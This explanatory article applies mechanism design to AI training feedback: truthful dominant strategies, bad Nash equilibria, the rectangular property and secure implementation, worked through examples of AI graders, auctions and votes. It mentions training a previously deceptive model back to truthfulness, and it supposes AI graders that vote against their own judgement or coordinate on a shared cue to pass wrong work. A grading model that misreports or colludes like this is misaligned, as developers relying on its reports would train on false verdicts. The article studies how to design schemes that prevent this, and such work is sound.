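# Truthful dominant strategies and unique Nash equilibria as design targets for AI feedback and reward schemes

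## Why a truthful scheme can still produce wrong results

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that starts from a desired result and works back to the rules that will produce it. It deals with cases where an authority needs information that only the participants have, such as what a painting is worth to each bidder or how much each household would value a new bridge. Participants may distort their answers when that benefits them, so economists look for rules that make honesty serve each participant's own interest. Researchers now apply the same theory to training AI models, because much of that training relies on reports that can't be assumed to be honest.

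In outline, a developer first trains a model to predict text, then adjusts it by rewarding some of its outputs over others. For hard questions the developer often has no answer key, so it asks people or other models for judgements, such as grades, votes, critiques or stated probabilities. Each judgement is a *report*. The *scheme* (economists say "mechanism") is the set of rules that turns the reports into rewards and a result, such as a verdict on an answer. A training algorithm then makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely and poorly rewarded behaviour less likely. A model's *policy* is its learned mapping from inputs to outputs. When the reporter is itself a model in training, the rewards also shape the policy that produces its next reports.

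Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, ran this loop without an answer key. Several models answered the same question, and a separate "expert" model scored each answer by estimating how much it helped the expert predict the others. The researchers paired the highest-scoring answer to each question with the lowest-scoring one and used 120,000 such pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive. The model recovered most of the truthfulness it had lost, although the expert had only 135 million parameters.

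According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), labellers may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated, and how a platform hires them affects which of these it gets. The rules for collecting their feedback therefore help determine what the model learns.

### Three graders and a wrong answer

In economics, a *game* is any situation in which each participant picks a strategy and each one's reward can depend on what all of them picked. Suppose three model graders check a wrong solution to a maths problem, and all three recognise that it is wrong. A grader's *signal* is what it privately observes or believes about the solution, and its strategy is a plan for what to report given that signal. Each grader votes "pass" or "fail" without seeing the other votes, and the majority vote becomes the verdict. Later the designer checks the solution and gives every grader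 a reward of 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong.

The designer also needs an *outcome rule*, which defines success by giving the result the designer wants for each combination of the participants' true preferences. Here, each grader's signal determines its preference. A grader that earns money only from correct verdicts and sees a mistake prefers the verdict "fail". When all three graders prefer "fail", the outcome rule gives "fail".

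One grader's reward depends on its own vote and on the other two votes:

| The other two vote | Reward for voting "fail" (honest) | Reward for voting "pass" |
|---|---|---|
| both "fail" | 1 | 1 |
| one "fail", one "pass" | 1 | 0 |
| both "pass" | 0 | 0 |

An honest vote never does worse than a dishonest one, and it does better when the other two graders split. A strategy that is at least as good as any other, whatever the other players do, is a *dominant strategy*. It is strictly dominant if it is better in every case, and weakly dominant if it is never worse but only sometimes better, as here. A grader in this scheme therefore has no reason to guess how the others will vote.

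If all three vote "pass", the verdict is wrong and everyone earns 0. If one grader switched to "fail", the other two votes would keep the verdict at "pass", and that grader would still earn 0. The three "pass" votes are therefore a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no participant can gain by changing its own while the others keep theirs. Two graders that switched together would correct the verdict, but the definition considers only one participant's change at a time.

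Three graders who each vote "pass" or "fail" can produce eight combinations of votes, five of which are equilibria. Four of the five give the right verdict, "fail". These are the unanimous "fail" vote and the three combinations with two "fail" votes and one "pass". Everyone earns 1 in these four, which is the most they can earn. The three combinations with two "pass" votes and one "fail" are not equilibria, because either "pass" voter could switch, reverse the verdict and earn 1. Unanimous "pass" is an equilibrium with the wrong verdict, because no grader can reverse it alone.

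The incentive to vote honestly also shrinks as the graders approach the wrong equilibrium. An honest vote matters only when the other two split. If each of the others votes "fail" with probability *q*, independently, they split with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is how much an honest vote adds to a grader's expected reward. The gain is 0.5 at *q* = 1/2, about 0.02 at *q* = 0.01, and zero at *q* = 0, where a training algorithm that compared the rewards for the two votes would find no difference.

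The wrong equilibrium is a practical concern because, contrary to a common assumption in game theory, people in laboratory experiments do not reliably avoid strategies like voting "pass" here, which is never better than voting "fail" and might be worse. Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007), in *Secure implementation*, cite experiments on auctions and public projects in which very few subjects revealed their true valuations, although doing so was a dominant strategy. Nishizaki (2018), in *Strategy-Proof Mechanism Design with Boundedly Rational Agents*, suggests that a participant may settle for a strategy that works best against what the others are actually doing, and never look for one that works best whatever the others do. A grader that votes "pass" when the other two do the same loses no reward, so its reward cannot show it that the vote was a mistake.

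Other schemes have this problem too. Nishizaki shows that majority voting between two options can withstand a limited number of such participants, but loses its guarantee when all of them may behave this way. Taking the median of numerical grades has the same weakness. Suppose the solution deserves 2 out of 10, all three graders know it and want the final grade to be as near to 2 as possible, and all three report 9. The median is 9, and no single grader can change it by reporting a different grade. Saijo and colleagues use the same argument against the median rule in voting, which otherwise has some of the best properties of any known rule.

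The second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, can also produce the wrong result even though bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy. Suppose the object is worth 10 to Ann and 6 to Bob, so Ann should get it, but Ann bids 0 and Bob bids 12. Bob wins and pays nothing. To win, Ann would have to bid above 12 and then pay 12 for something worth 10 to her, so she has no reason to change her bid. Bob has no reason to change his either, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Bob benefits from it, whereas the graders all lose from their bad equilibrium.

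### Two design targets

These cases suggest two separate demands on a scheme:

- **Truth is dominant.** Each participant has an honest strategy that is at least as good as any other, whatever the others do, and when everyone is honest the result is right.
- **Every Nash equilibrium gives the right result.** No set of strategies from which nobody gains by moving leads to a result that the designer does not want.

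Saijo and colleagues call a scheme that meets both at once a *secure implementation* of the outcome rule. They proved that two formal conditions determine which outcome rules allow one.

When truth is a dominant strategy, a grader does not need to guess how the others will vote. Suppose instead that each grader earned 1 for voting with the majority, whether or not the majority was right, as a designer who could not check the solution might well arrange. A grader that saw the mistake would earn its reward for an honest vote if the other two were honest, but lose it if both voted "pass", so it would have to predict their votes before choosing its own. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, make the general point that penalising disagreement pushes AI agents towards similar actions, but that they may all settle on the same fixed action regardless of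 the facts. Even if every equilibrium of a scheme were good, some of this difficulty would remain unless honesty were dominant. Each player's best choice would still depend on choices that are hard to predict, and the players might not reach any equilibrium. Saijo and colleagues give this as their reason for not relying on Nash equilibrium alone.

Requiring a unique, truthful Nash equilibrium rules out wrong equilibria, which can remain if truth-telling only has to be a dominant strategy. A strategy counts as dominant if it is at least as good as every other, even if others are equally good. For example, if every grader receives a flat fee of 1 per vote, honesty is dominant, but so is voting "pass" every time or voting at random. Every combination of votes is then a Nash equilibrium, including the wrong ones.

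If the designer can check the solution, as the example assumed, paying each grader 1 when *its own vote* is right and 0 otherwise meets both demands in the three-grader case. "Fail" then earns 1 and "pass" earns 0 whatever the others do, so honesty is strictly dominant and unanimous "fail" is the only equilibrium. The original scheme went wrong, even though the designer eventually learned the truth, because it tied each grader's pay to a verdict that the grader usually could not change.

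People who ask for a "unique" equilibrium generally mean a unique result. As Saijo and colleagues point out, secure implementation allows several Nash equilibria as long as all of them lead to results the designer accepts. In the original scheme, the three equilibria with one stray "pass" vote do not change the verdict. They do matter if the designer also wants to use the individual votes, for instance to train another grader, because one vote in three is then false. The designer therefore has to decide what counts as the result before judging whether an extra equilibrium is harmless.

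Whether a scheme has bad equilibria also depends on which outcomes the designer accepts. Suppose that a solution enters a training set only if all three graders pass it, and each grader again earns 1 when the decision is right. A wrong solution can no longer be admitted in equilibrium, because any one grader could block it and would gain by doing so. But when the solution is correct, unanimous "fail" is still an equilibrium, as it was under majority voting, because one grader that switches to "pass" changes nothing. This equilibrium is bad if the designer wants correct solutions to get in, but the scheme has no bad equilibria if the designer always accepts leaving a solution out. Saijo and colleagues describe a veto rule of this kind for public projects, and it passes their test because they count the status quo as acceptable in every case.

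### Why designers of training want both

A developer cannot tell a policy's motives from its outputs. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, treats checking whether a model produces harmless-looking outputs "for the right reason" as a separate research problem. A developer does, however, choose the rewards. Bergemann and colleagues compare the developer to an auctioneer, who can raise revenue without a satisfactory account of how the human brain makes choices. They add that the developer, unlike an auctioneer, can raise the stakes at will, because a larger reward for a model need not cost any money.

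On this view, a scheme that meets both targets would be valuable because its guarantee would not depend on knowing what each model expects the others to do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) funded the work by Bergemann and colleagues. Its *Economic Theory and Game Theory* lists the search for incentives that lead strategic AI agents to desirable equilibria as a research priority. Hilton (2025), in *UK AISI Alignment Team*, describes a plan to combine theory about the equilibria of training with evidence of what training actually produces. The evidence is needed because the theory assumes that a participant pursues its reward, which may not be true of a trained policy. AISI's agenda also notes that, unlike in most economic models, training can change the AI's own preferences in response to its past behavior.

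The theory written for AI has so far made more progress on honesty than on ruling out bad equilibria. Qiu and colleagues prove that, under their scoring method and assuming all the models share the same prior beliefs, honest answering is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher reward. This guarantee doesn't rule out bad equilibria. The three-grader scheme has the same property, since honest voting gives each grader the maximum reward of 1, yet unanimous "pass" is still an equilibrium. Bergemann and colleagues leave the general problem of ruling out every bad equilibrium to what they call important future work. They do solve a special case in which two agents with unknown biases choose actions and each agent's reward depends on the gap between the two actions. It has a single equilibrium, with both actions as close to the right one as the designer likes, but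 the designer must know in advance exactly how one agent's bias varies with the other's.

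## Testing a scheme on paper

A designer can find the bad equilibria of a three-grader vote by listing all eight combinations of votes. Listing combinations soon becomes impractical, because a scheme may offer many strategies and the designer has to consider every set of preferences the participants might have. Saijo and colleagues proved that the designer can check two properties of the outcome rule without examining the strategies.

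Let *tᵢ* be participant *i*'s true preferences and *t* the full list of everyone's. The outcome rule *f* assigns a result *f(t)* to each list. A scheme *securely implements* the rule if, for every possible *t*, at least one combination of dominant strategies gives *f(t)* and every Nash equilibrium does too. The same scheme has to meet both conditions for every *t* because the designer doesn't know which *t* is the true one.

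A "result" includes everything the participants care about. Under majority voting with a reward for a right verdict, the graders care only about the verdict, so the verdict is the whole result. If a scheme paid each grader separately, the result would also include the payments. The checks below apply to rules that give exactly one result for each *t*. Rules that accept several results, such as the veto rule, need separate treatment.

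The simplest scheme is the *direct scheme*, which asks every participant for its preferences and applies *f* to the answers. Let *r* be the list of reports, which may differ from *t*. The result when participant *i* tells the truth and everyone else reports as in *r* is *f(tᵢ, r₋ᵢ)*. Let *vᵢ(x)* be the value of result *x* to participant *i*, given its true preferences.

### Step 1: check that truth is dominant

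An outcome rule is *strategy-proof* if, for every participant, every true preference and every list of reports,

*vᵢ(f(tᵢ, r₋ᵢ)) ≥ vᵢ(f(r))*.

To check whether truth is a dominant strategy for everyone, the designer takes one participant, fixes its true preferences and the others' reports, and compares the truth with every possible lie. The designer then repeats the comparison for every other participant and every other combination of preferences and reports. The rule fails if any lie gives a participant a better outcome than the truth.

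Majority voting passes the test. For a grader that prefers "fail", the earlier table of rewards contains every comparison needed, and honest voting never earns less than dishonest voting. For a grader that prefers "pass", the same table applies with the labels swapped.

### Step 2: check the rectangular property

The second check concerns lies that cost the liar nothing. An outcome rule has the *rectangular property* if, for every *t* and every *r*:

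if *vᵢ(f(r)) = vᵢ(f(tᵢ, r₋ᵢ))* for every participant *i*, then *f(r) = f(t)*.

The "if" part describes a list of reports at which no participant would change its own payoff by switching to the truth while the others kept their reports. The "then" part requires such a list to give the right result.

With two participants, the condition fits in a two-by-two table. *Implementation in Dominant Strategies under Complete and Incomplete Information* (Repullo, 1985) gives an example with four possible results, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Each cell below shows the result, then its value to participant 1 and to participant 2.

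| | Participant 2 tells the truth | Participant 2 lies |
|---|---|---|
| **Participant 1 tells the truth** | *a* (2, 2) | *b* (4, 2) |
| **Participant 1 lies** | *c* (2, 4) | *d* (4, 4) |

The right result is *a*, in the top left corner. To apply the test, start in the opposite corner, where both lie and the result is *d*:

- If participant 1 alone switches to the truth, the result moves up from *d* to *b*. Participant 1 gets 4 either way.
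- If participant 2 alone switches to the truth, the result moves left from *d* to *c*. Participant 2 also gets 4 either way.

Neither participant's payoff changes, so the rectangular property requires *d* and *a* to be the same result. They differ, so the rule fails. The property is called rectangular because it concerns the four corners of a rectangle. If the participants are indifferent along the two sides that meet at the false corner, the opposite corner must have the same result.

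The rule in this example passes the first step. Neither participant can change its own payoff by lying when it has the preferences in the table, and Repullo chose the other possible preferences so that lying never raises its payoff under those either.

For a strategy-proof rule, the rectangular property means that whenever false reports lead to a wrong result, at least one participant would strictly gain by switching to the truth on its own. The designer can therefore go through the wrong results one at a time and look for such a participant in each case.

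If truth is strictly dominant, there is no need to check for untruthful equilibria, because anyone who lies would gain by switching to the truth. A scheme can also pass when truth is only weakly dominant, provided that lies that don't lower the liar's payoff can't combine to change the result.

### Why the two checks are enough

In their main theorem, Saijo and colleagues prove that an outcome rule is securely implementable if and only if it is strategy-proof and has the rectangular property. The proof needs only the definitions.

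Suppose first that the rule has both properties, and use the direct scheme.

1. Because the rule is strategy-proof, truth is a dominant strategy for everyone, and honest reports give *f(t)*. This meets the first demand of secure implementation.
2. Now let *r* be any Nash equilibrium of the direct scheme. Nobody gains by changing its report, so in particular nobody gains by switching to the truth: *vᵢ(f(r)) ≥ vᵢ(f(tᵢ, r₋ᵢ))*.
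3. Strategy-proofness gives the same inequality in the other direction, so the two values are equal for every participant.
4. The rectangular property then gives *f(r) = f(t)*. Every Nash equilibrium therefore has the right result, which meets the second demand.

For the other direction, suppose some scheme securely implements the rule. For each participant and each set of preferences it might have, we choose one strategy that is dominant under those preferences. When everyone plays a dominant strategy, nobody can gain by changing, so the combination is a Nash equilibrium and must give the result the rule prescribes.

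To show that the rule is strategy-proof:

1. Let the others play the strategies chosen for the preferences *r₋ᵢ*. If participant *i* plays the strategy chosen for its true preferences, the result is *f(tᵢ, r₋ᵢ)*. If it plays the strategy chosen for some other preferences *rᵢ*, the result is *f(r)*.
2. The strategy for its true preferences is dominant, so *f(tᵢ, r₋ᵢ)* is worth at least as much to participant *i* as *f(r)*. This is the definition of strategy-proofness.

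To show that it has the rectangular property:

1. Take a *t* and an *r* that meet the "if" part of the property, so that *f(r)* and *f(tᵢ, r₋ᵢ)* are worth the same to each participant *i*.
2. Suppose the true preferences are *t*, but everyone plays the strategy chosen for *r*. The result is *f(r)*.
3. The best that participant *i* could do is to play its dominant strategy, which would give *f(tᵢ, r₋ᵢ)*. That is worth no more to it than *f(r)*, so it has no reason to change.
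4. The same holds for everyone, so this combination of strategies is a Nash equilibrium under the true preferences *t*. Since the scheme is secure, its result must be right, and *f(r) = f(t)*.

The two halves of the proof together show that if any scheme securely implements a rule, the rule has both properties, so the direct scheme securely implements it too. If a rule lacks either property, extra rounds, longer menus of messages and other complications cannot make it securely implementable. The designer has to change the rule itself, which may mean changing the rewards, or accept a weaker guarantee.

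### The three graders again

Majority voting passed the first step, so the result depends on the second. Suppose all three graders see that the solution is wrong but still vote "pass".

1. The true preferences are (fail, fail, fail), and the right verdict is "fail". The reports are (pass, pass, pass), and the verdict is "pass".
2. For grader 1, the verdict "pass" is worth 0. If grader 1 alone switched to the truth, the reports would be (fail, pass, pass), and the verdict would still be "pass", worth 0. Its payoff does not change.
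3. The same calculation holds for graders 2 and 3.
4. The rectangular property therefore requires *f*(pass, pass, pass) = *f*(fail, fail, fail). The left side is "pass" and the right side is "fail".

The test fails at line 4.

The whole test can be done by hand. Three graders with two possible preferences each have eight possible lists of true preferences and eight possible lists of reports, which makes 64 pairs. In 32 of these, the reports give the wrong verdict. In 24 of the 32, some grader would gain by switching to the truth. The other eight all involve unanimous votes, including some where the graders' true preferences differ. For example, if two graders see a mistake and the third sees none, a unanimous "pass" is still a bad equilibrium.

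Paying each grader for its own vote changes the answer because each grader's pay now depends on a vote that is part of the result the rule assigns. Truthful voting is then strictly dominant, and the rule passes both steps.

### Splitting the second step in two

Saijo and colleagues also show that the rectangular property is equivalent to two simpler properties taken together:

- **Non-bossiness.** No participant can change the result without changing its own payoff.
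- **The outcome-rectangular property.** If switching any one participant's report to the truth would leave the result *f(r)* unchanged, then *f(r) = f(t)*.

To see why they are equivalent, suppose a rule has the rectangular property. If one participant changes its report without affecting its own payoff, and everyone else was already honest, then no participant's own payoff depends on whether it submits the truth or its actual report. By the rectangular property, the result has not changed, so the rule is non-bossy. The rule also has the outcome-rectangular property, because a participant that cannot change the result cannot change its payoff.

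Conversely, suppose a rule has both simpler properties, and no participant's payoff would change if that participant alone switched to reporting the truth. By non-bossiness, no such switch changes the result. By the outcome-rectangular property, the result must then be the same as if everyone had reported truthfully.

The split version is easier to use when participants are never indifferent between different results. Non-bossiness then holds automatically, and the designer can ignore payoffs in the second step. In majority voting, for example, a grader always prefers one verdict to the other, so the rule is non-bossy. It fails only the outcome-rectangular property.

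The split also helps when payments make a rule bossy, because the designer can then reject the rule with one example, without looking for a bad equilibrium. In a second-price auction, Bob can raise a losing bid from 6 to 7 without changing his own payoff, but Ann, who wins, then pays 7 instead of 6, so the rule is bossy.

*Secure Implementation: An Alternative Characterization* (Mizukami and Wakayama, 2008) gives another version, which reduces to a single condition when the number of possible results is finite. Each participant has a list of the results it could bring about by changing only its own report. Suppose preferences change, but no participant newly prefers a result on its list to the current result. The condition, *restricted monotonicity*, requires the rule to keep the current result. When there are infinitely many possible results, the rule must also ensure that every participant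 always has a best result on its list.

Under majority voting, if all three graders want "pass", none of them can change the verdict alone, so each grader's list contains only "pass". If all three then want "fail" instead, the lists still contain nothing better than "pass", so the condition requires the verdict to stay the same. Majority rule changes it to "fail", which violates the condition.

### Why dominant strategies alone promise less

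Before secure implementation, economists had an intermediate goal called *dominant-strategy implementation*. It requires every combination of dominant strategies to give the right result but places no condition on other Nash equilibria. For direct schemes, Saijo and colleagues show that a rule meets this goal exactly when it is strategy-proof and *weakly non-bossy*. A rule is weakly non-bossy if any change in a participant's report that alters the result in some case also alters that participant's payoff in at least one case, not necessarily the same one.

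Majority voting achieves dominant-strategy implementation even though it has a bad equilibrium in which graders that want "fail" all vote "pass". That equilibrium doesn't count against it because voting "pass" is not a dominant strategy for a grader that wants "fail".

In Repullo's example, the direct scheme fails even the intermediate goal. With the preferences in the table, lying is as good as telling the truth whatever the other participant does, so both reports are dominant. If both participants lie, they are each playing a dominant strategy, and the scheme gives the wrong result.

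Repullo showed that a more complicated scheme appears to solve this problem. He gave each participant a third strategy that nobody has a reason to prefer. Its only effect is to make lying worse than telling the truth when the other participant uses it. For example, if participant 2 plays its third strategy, participant 1 gets 4 from the strategy that replaces the truth and 2 from the one that replaces the lie. Truth is now the only dominant strategy for each participant, so the scheme implements the rule in dominant strategies.

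However, the wrong result can still be an equilibrium. If both participants play the strategies that replace the lies, the result is *d*, as before, and neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Each also gets 4, compared with 2 when both play their dominant strategies, so they have a shared reason to stay at *d*.

Repullo proved that whenever an indirect scheme implements a rule in dominant strategies and the corresponding direct scheme does not, the indirect scheme has a bad Nash equilibrium. Its extra strategies remove the ambiguity about which strategy is dominant but leave the bad equilibrium in place. He concluded that designers should aim for schemes whose Nash equilibria are all good, and use dominant strategies only to show that suitable direct schemes exist. Saijo and colleagues instead require that a scheme both implement the rule in dominant strategies and have only good Nash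 equilibria.

### What participants believe about each other

The usual definition of Nash equilibrium assumes that every participant knows everyone's true preferences. But a grader that cannot see what the others noticed has to rely on its beliefs about them when it chooses its plan for what to report. A set of plans is a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium* if no participant can raise its expected payoff, given its own beliefs, by changing only its own plan.

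Saijo and colleagues prove that the two-step test covers this case. If a rule passes, every Bayesian Nash equilibrium of its direct scheme gives the right result, whatever the participants believe and even if their beliefs conflict. The proof again compares each participant's plan with simply telling the truth:

1. In equilibrium, a participant's plan does at least as well on average as always telling the truth.
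2. Strategy-proofness makes telling the truth at least as good in each individual case.
3. Both can hold only if the plan and the truth do equally well in every case to which the participant gives positive probability.
4. In any case that all the participants consider possible, everyone is therefore indifferent between its report and the truth, and the rectangular property makes the result right.

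If even one participant is certain that a situation cannot arise, and it does, the theorem guarantees nothing about the result in that situation.

The designer can use such a scheme without knowing the beliefs. By contrast, a seller who wants the most revenue from an auction may have to set a minimum price that depends on the bidders' likely valuations. The guarantee for the scoring method of Qiu and colleagues also depends on beliefs, because it assumes all the models share a prior.

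Conversely, if the designer cannot rule out that the participants know each other's preferences exactly, a rule that fails either step cannot be securely implemented for all the possible beliefs. Requiring only that honesty be an equilibrium of the direct scheme for all those beliefs, instead of a dominant strategy, does not help. A participant might be certain that the others will make any particular set of reports, so honesty must be its best choice against every set, which makes honesty a dominant strategy.

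Some rules that fail the test might still work through indirect schemes in which participants also report their beliefs. Saijo and colleagues discuss one such scheme but doubt its practical value, because it is complex and it may be hard to prevent everyone from reporting the same wrong belief.

Hagiwara (2019), in *Double Implementation in Dominant Strategy Equilibria and Ex Post Equilibria*, proposes a less demanding target than secure implementation for participants who know only their own preferences. In an *ex post equilibrium*, each participant has a plan, and the resulting reports form a Nash equilibrium for every possible list of true preferences. The target requires every ex post equilibrium, as well as the dominant-strategy equilibrium, to give the right result. Some rules that fail secure implementation meet this target, because a bad equilibrium at one list of preferences may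 not extend to a plan that works at all of them. Majority voting still fails, because it is an ex post equilibrium for all three graders to vote "pass" whatever they see, since no grader can change the verdict alone.

### Reports that move together

The participants' choices may also be linked. Suppose that all three graders have learned to vote "pass" on any solution written in a confident style and to vote honestly on the rest. The style is no evidence of whether the solution is right, but it coordinates their votes. When a confidently written solution is wrong, no grader gains by voting "fail", because the other two will vote "pass". This is a *correlated equilibrium*, in which participants' strategies may depend on a shared or related cue and nobody gains by departing from the strategy for the cue they receive. Nash equilibria, including those in which each participant randomises independently,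 are a special case.

Saijo and colleagues show that the same two properties also rule out bad correlated equilibria. The argument is the same as for beliefs, except that random cues replace uncertainty about preferences. In a correlated equilibrium, following the cue must do at least as well on average as telling the truth. Telling the truth is at least as good in every case, so the two must do equally well for every combination of reports that can occur. The rectangular property then ensures that each of those combinations gives the right result. Their proof assumes finite sets of preferences and strategies. This matters for trained models because some learning processes lead to correlated equilibria without settling on a single Nash equilibrium.

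### Allowing only a few errant participants

Secure implementation produces the intended result even if every participant plays some best response other than its dominant strategy. Nishizaki defines *k-secure implementation* for designers who expect at most *k* participants to do this while the rest play their dominant strategies. It is the same as dominant-strategy implementation when *k* is 0, and the same as secure implementation when *k* is the total number of participants.

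The corresponding test for the direct scheme still requires the rule to be strategy-proof, but weakens the second requirement to the *k-rectangular property*. This property is weak non-bossiness at *k* = 0, non-bossiness at *k* = 1 and the full rectangular property when *k* includes everyone. For values in between, it is an open question whether an indirect scheme could work where the direct one doesn't, so a rule that fails this test might still be *k*-securely implementable.

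Majority voting passes the test when only one grader votes against its own judgment. If that vote changed the verdict, the grader would gain by switching back, so the vote would not be a best response. The scheme can fail when two of three graders vote this way. If the third grader sincerely misses a mistake and the two who see it also vote "pass", neither of them can reverse the verdict alone.

For an odd number *n* of voters, Nishizaki proves that majority voting is safe if more than *n*/2 + *k* of them truly prefer the same option. With five graders, two of them errant, this requires all five to agree. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Nishizaki gives a four-to-one split as an example of failure, in which two of the four vote for the wrong option and it wins three to two. But either of those two would gain by voting honestly, which would reverse the verdict, so the votes are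 not an equilibrium. A true three-to-two split does fail, because two errant votes produce a four-to-one verdict that nobody can reverse alone.

A preference for honesty would help even more. Nishizaki cites a proof by the economist Alejandro Saporiti that strategy-proofness alone is necessary and sufficient for secure implementation when participants are partially honest, meaning they tell the truth whenever lying brings them no benefit. A partially honest grader would not stay at a unanimous but wrong "pass", because its false vote gains it nothing. Whether a trained model has this preference is an empirical question.

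### The assumptions behind the test

The theorems assume that each participant's value for a result depends only on its own preferences, which economists call *private values*. Graders who earn money for right verdicts satisfy this only if each is sure of its own judgement. Suppose there are three graders, each grader's signal is independently right 70% of the time, and wrong and right solutions are equally common. A grader that sees a mistake thinks the solution is wrong with probability 0.7. If it learned that the other two saw no mistake, that probability would fall to 0.3, and it would prefer the verdict "pass". Its preference depends on what the others saw, so the two-step test does not apply as it stands. Hagiwara notes that his results can extend to such cases, but only under a stronger condition than strategy-proofness, one that few interesting rules satisfy.

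The theorems also assume that each participant's preferences stay fixed while its reports vary. If a training algorithm changes a model's goals, the model may therefore no longer meet the conditions the designer checked.

Finally, the test covers only deviations by one participant at a time. Suppose two graders check a wrong solution, and each earns 1 for a correct vote plus 2 if the other grader votes "pass". Voting "fail" always earns a grader 1 more than voting "pass", so honesty is strictly dominant and the scheme passes both steps. But the graders earn 2 each if both vote "pass" and only 1 each if both are honest. Neither gains by switching to "pass" alone, but a pair that could coordinate and trust each other would prefer to both vote "pass".

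## Which outcome rules pass the test

Whether an outcome rule passes the two-step test depends largely on whether the decision can vary continuously and whether the scheme can pay the participants. When both conditions hold, rules that maximise participants' total benefit can pass. Saijo and colleagues show that when either does not, a rule passes only by giving up some of that benefit or letting one participant decide.

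### Choosing a quantity

Suppose Carol and Dan must settle on one number. Carol wants 2, Dan wants 8, and each loses the square of the distance between the chosen number and their ideal. The total loss is smallest at the average, 5. If the scheme averaged their reports and Dan reported 8, Carol could report −4 and get 2.

A *Groves scheme*, named after the economist Theodore Groves, removes this temptation by charging each participant for the loss that the decision causes the others, calculated from the others' reports. If Dan reports 8, Carol faces these costs:

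| Carol's report | Chosen number | Her own loss | Her payment | Her total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (true) | 5 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| −4 | 2 | 0 | 36 | 36 |

The same holds whatever Dan reports. If he reports *r* and the scheme chooses *y*, Carol's total cost is (*y* − 2)² + (*y* − *r*)², which is smallest when *y* is halfway between 2 and *r*. The scheme always picks the halfway point between the two reports, so Carol gets her best result only by reporting 2. If she reports 2 + *d*, the chosen number is *d*/2 away from the best one for her, which raises her total cost by *d*²/2. Honest reporting is therefore strictly dominant and the only Nash equilibrium. With *n* participants, the same lie raises her total cost by *d*²/*n*, so the incentive to report honestly weakens as the group grows.

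The designer may add to each payment any amount that depends only on the other participants' reports, such as a fixed refund, because no one can influence the amount added to their own payment. The scheme assumes that the designer knows how quickly losses grow with distance, and that participants value payments and the decision on the same scale.

A Groves scheme can pass even when truth is only weakly dominant. Saijo and colleagues consider dividing a cake among people who value it to different degrees. Someone with a low valuation may get no cake, and would still get none after a slight misreport. The misreport is harmless if it also leaves everyone else's payment unchanged, which the designer can ensure by making the added amount a constant.

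But the scheme fails if one person's valuation can be high enough to win the whole cake. Suppose a share *s* is worth *θ* ln(1 + *s*) to a person, where *θ* can be anything from 1 to 3. If Carol's true *θ* is 2 and Dan's is 1.5, the best division gives Carol about 71% of the cake. If Carol reports 3 and Dan reports 1, she gets all of it. Neither would change the division or the payments by switching to the truth alone, so the wrong division is an equilibrium. With this formula, the problem disappears if the highest possible *θ* is less than twice the lowest.

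Rounding also creates bad equilibria. Suppose the number chosen for Carol and Dan must be whole, and they report 3.2 and 9.2. The average is 6.2, which rounds to 6. If only one of them switched to the truth, the average would be 5.6, which also rounds to 6. Neither gains by changing, so 6 is an equilibrium result even though the right result is 5. The error here is only one step on the scale, and a scale in tenths would reduce it to a tenth.

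### Yes-or-no decisions

A yes-or-no decision is the coarsest possible scale, and the damage there has no such limit. Suppose Carol and Dan are deciding on a project worth 3 to Carol and 4 to Dan after costs. Under the *pivotal scheme*, a type of Groves scheme, each reports a value, and the project goes ahead if the two reports sum to at least zero. If one person's report reverses the decision that the other's report alone would have produced, that person pays the absolute value of the other's report.

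If both are honest, the project goes ahead and neither pays. Now suppose Carol reports −5 and Dan reports −4:

1. The sum is −9, so the scheme rejects the project and both get 0.
2. To reverse the decision, Carol would have to report at least 4. She would then pay 4 for a project worth 3 to her.
3. Dan would have to report at least 5. He would then pay 5 for a project worth 4 to him.

Neither gains by changing, so the wrong decision is a Nash equilibrium. The same is true whenever Carol reports less than −4 and Dan reports less than −3.

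Changing the payments cannot solve the problem. Saijo and colleagues prove that when participants' values can be any number, no securely implementable rule for a yes-or-no decision always maximises the total value, even if the designer is willing to add or remove money. The proof uses a pair of lies like those above, each negative enough that the decision would be "no" even if the other participant reported honestly. If Carol alone switched to the truth, the decision would stay the same. Her payment would too, because otherwise one of her two reports would bring her less money for the same decision and could not be dominant. The same is true of Dan. The rectangular property then requires the decision to be "no" when both are honest, but the total value is positive, so a rule that maximises it would choose "yes". With more participants, two lie in this way and the rest are honest.

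Restricting reports to a narrower range does not remove the difficulty. Requiring reports to lie between −2 and 5 rules out the lies of −5 and −4. But if the project is worth 1 to each participant, it is still a bad equilibrium for both to report −2, since either would have to pay 2 to get a project worth 1 to them.

The veto rule, under which a project needs everyone's consent, passes without payments, but only because it treats rejection as acceptable in every case. It blocks a project worth 100 to two people and −1 to a third, and it may block even a project that everyone wants.

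### Auctions and medians

A second-price auction also makes a discrete choice, since one bidder gets the whole object. In the earlier example, the object was worth 10 to Ann and only 6 to Bob, but Bob won in equilibrium by bidding 12 while Ann bid 0. Any bid above 10 from Bob and any bid below 6 from Ann also form an equilibrium in which Bob wins.

The auction is also bossy, since the losing bid sets the winner's price. *Bossiness and Implementability in Pure Exchange Economies* (Mizukami and Wakayama, 2005) explains that economists usually tolerate this because they assume that selfish people will not deliberately change what others get when they gain nothing by it. But selfishness gives a losing bidder no reason to avoid such a change either. The paper also describes a voluntary trading rule that one scheme can implement in dominant strategies and another in Nash equilibrium. Secure implementation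 is more demanding because it requires a single scheme to do both, and no scheme can do that for this rule.

The median rule fails for a different reason. Participants can choose any point on a continuous scale, and they receive no payments. Saijo and colleagues note that every point on the scale is an equilibrium outcome, whatever the participants want, because no one can move the median alone when everyone has chosen the same point.

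Preferences are *single-peaked* when each participant has one ideal point and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. With such preferences and no payments, any securely implementable rule that always gives one result has a dictator, who gets their favourite among all the results the rule can produce.

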